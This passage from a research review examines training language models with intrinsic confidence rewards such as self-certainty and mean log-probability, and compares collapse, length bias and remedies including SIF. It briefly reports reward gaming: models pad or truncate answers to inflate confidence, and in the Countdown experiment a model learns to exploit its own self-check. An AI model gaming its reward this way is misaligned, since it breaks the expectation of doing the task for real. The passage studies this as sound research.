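He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using mean log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it had favoured at the start, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

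They also compared five rewards on a collection of about 17,000 problems, tuning the settings for each. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short. Mean log-probability and mean token entropy led to repetitive padding. Self-certainty and agreement with the majority answer led to a slower decline. These results match the Intuitor ablations on a different base model. Nearly all the settings eventually led to a decline, and even a run that combined the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

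The evidence for self-certainty is mixed, because different groups got different results from the same models. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B scored 49.6% on MATH500 after 60 updates, while Zhao and colleagues reported 61.2% after 58. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* describes runs of Intuitor on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B in which self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on MATH fell to zero. Zhao and colleagues had reported steady improvement for the same Llama model.

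### Why length moved in opposite directions

The Intuitor ablations and the programming study differ in several ways at once:

| | Intuitor ablations | Programming study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5 base models | Reasoning model |
| Task | Mathematics | Programming |
| Token limit | 3,072 | 8,192 |
| Answers per question | 7 | 16 |
| Drift penalty β | 0.005 (0.0005 in the list of settings) | 0 |
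| Updates | 58, more in some tests | Up to 200 |
| Scorer | Current model | Current model |
| Effect of averaged rewards | Mostly longer answers | Shorter answers by update 100 |

The drift penalty does not explain the difference. When Jin and colleagues added a penalty of 0.005, answers still shrank to between about 1,040 and 1,460 tokens. Zhao and colleagues removed the penalty from Intuitor, and accuracy on MATH500 fell only slightly, from 61.2% to 59.8%.

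The token limit is not a sufficient explanation either. One model's answers averaged 7,300 tokens, which left little room to grow under a limit of 8,192. But its answers still collapsed to short ones when Jin and colleagues doubled the limit.

The task can't be the whole reason either. Zhao and colleagues also trained the Qwen2.5-3B base model on programming problems with self-certainty as the reward. Over 50 updates, it went from writing code with a brief comment to writing a plan, the code and a detailed explanation. The evidence is a set of example answers rather than a measurement of length, but the answers clearly grew longer.

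Training duration explains some of the disagreement about accuracy. In the programming study, self-certainty peaked at about update 50, so a run of 58 updates would have looked like a success. Duration doesn't explain whether answers first get longer or shorter, but it may explain why they later grow to the token limit. One test partly supports this. When Jin and colleagues trained on each batch three times instead of once, answers reached the limit by update 79 with the reward for the gap between the top two tokens, but they were still short at update 103 with mean log-probability as the reward.

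A frozen scorer explains the added problems in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but not the contrast in the table, because both studies otherwise used the current model as the scorer.

This leaves the starting model as the most likely explanation. *PEAR* found that a reasoning model writes a long stretch of uncertain thinking followed by a more predictable final answer. Such a model can raise its average confidence by shortening the thinking. A base model that writes brief solutions has less thinking to cut, but it can raise its average by adding predictable explanation. The correlations that Cheng, Tian and Xu measured on coding tasks also support this explanation.

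Several results do not fit this explanation well. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which has no separate thinking stage, also wrote shorter answers under all four rewards. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is instruction-trained, but its answers became longer when Zhao and colleagues trained it on self-certainty. The Qwen2.5-3B base model wrote longer answers in their entropy experiment, whereas Zhang and colleagues report that training on the same reward collapsed before update 40. The collapsed runs had extremely large gradients and a sudden drop in length, so an unstable update may have caused the collapse, rather than a gradual preference for short answers.

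Zhang and colleagues tested whether the starting model determines the gain in accuracy. They averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-trained version in different proportions, then trained each mixture on self-certainty. Mixtures with at most 15% of the instruction-trained weights started with an entropy of 0.49 or more and improved substantially. The mixture with 20% started at 0.44 and improved little or not at all. However, mixing the weights changes more than entropy, and the experiment measured accuracy, not length.

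A direct test would sample many answers per question before training, calculate the correlation between length and reward within each question, and check whether this correlation predicts how answer length first changes. Repeating the measurement during training would show whether the correlation changes sign when the trend in length reverses.

### Remedies and their results

Dividing the summed log-probability by length replaced one failure with another in the Intuitor ablations. Most other remedies limit how far training can go.

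#### Stopping early or using less data

In the programming study, stopping after 30 to 50 updates would have kept most of the gains. But the right stopping point depends on the model and the reward, and finding it requires some problems with known answers.

A drift penalty slows the decline. With β = 0.005, the run rewarded for mean log-probability on programming problems ended at 14.2%, compared with 13.9% without a penalty. Answers did not grow to the token limit, but they still collapsed to about 1,170 tokens.

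Small training sets can prevent collapse, at least with a different intrinsic reward. He and colleagues rewarded agreement with the majority answer and trained for 600 updates on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The model also drifted less from its starting version on the smallest set. They suggest that the model adapts to the individual problems without changing its general behaviour. When Jin and colleagues trained on 279 programming problems with averaged confidence rewards, answer length still collapsed, though later, at around update 70.

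#### Combining confidence with verified rewards

Another idea is to train on confidence first, then switch to verified rewards before the decline. Results conflict. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass on self-certainty and then one on verified rewards, the model scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes on verified rewards. Averaging the two kinds of advantage in every update did not help.

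On programming problems, Jin and colleagues trained with self-certainty as the reward, then switched to verified rewards for 40 more updates. Switching at update 50 gave 15.1%, about the same as the 15.4% from verified rewards alone, but switching at update 80 gave 12.5%, and at update 105, 12.0%. A model that has become nearly certain of every token writes almost identical answers, which leaves GRPO with few differences to learn from.

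Larger models may need less help. With Qwen3-4B and a 16,384-token limit, training on self-certainty reached 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% for verified rewards, and kept that lead until training ended at update 105. On a newer version, the two were almost equal. Answers also shrank less than in the other models. But size isn't the only factor, since Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct collapsed much as the 1.5B model did.

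#### Selective internal feedback

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026) changes how self-certainty is turned into a reward. The researchers first sorted each answer's tokens by self-certainty and trained separate models, each rewarded for the average self-certainty of a different band. Rewarding only the most certain 10% of tokens produced fast gains followed by a severe decline. Rewarding the least certain 10% kept more of the early improvement, and validation accuracy ended near 60%.

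Their method, SIF, compares whole profiles of certainty instead of one average:

1. It sets aside answers below a minimum length.
2. It sorts the tokens of each remaining answer from most to least certain and averages self-certainty within several windows of equal width, spread across the ranking.
3. It compares every pair of answers to the same question, window by window. An answer beats another if it is more certain in enough of the windows.
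4. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.

GRPO then uses these rewards as usual, skipping questions whose answers all have the same reward.

The minimum length removes the incentive to write extremely short answers, because the method sets aside answers below it and those can't earn a reward. The windows also make padding less useful. Adding many highly predictable tokens can raise a single average close to their own level, but it can win each window only once. Length still matters at the two ends of the ranking, because a longer answer has more tokens from which to fill both the most certain window, which helps it, and the least certain window, which hurts it. These effects may partly cancel in the vote.

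These are average accuracies on 12 tests of mathematics and science. The figures for Intuitor and verified rewards come from the version that did best on validation problems, and those for SIF from the end of training:

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | SIF | Verified rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
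| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

Training with SIF gave higher accuracy than training with Intuitor on all three models, even though the comparison used Intuitor's best version. SIF also gave higher accuracy than verified rewards on both Qwen models. Accuracy alone can't show how much of the improvement comes from reducing length bias.

#### Checking answers or removing the length trend

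On some tasks, a model's check of its own answer can serve as the reward. He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Each model wrote an expression and then, when prompted separately, judged whether it was correct. Both models became more accurate with this reward than with mean log-probability. At about update 200, the judgements became less reliable as the model learned to exploit them, but they later recovered. The method relies on answers being much easier to check than to find. Its success can also depend on how the prompt asks for the judgement. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two versions, whereas the instruction-trained Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with both.

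The covariance formula suggests a more direct correction for length. One could fit a line relating advantage to length among answers to the same question, using one slope for the whole batch, and subtract the fitted line from the advantages. The average covariance between advantage and length would then be zero, removing the first-order drift in the idealised update. But this would also block useful changes in length. Verified rewards shortened answers to programming problems by about 2,000 tokens, and a model that keeps checking a correct answer until it runs out of space needs to learn to stop sooner.
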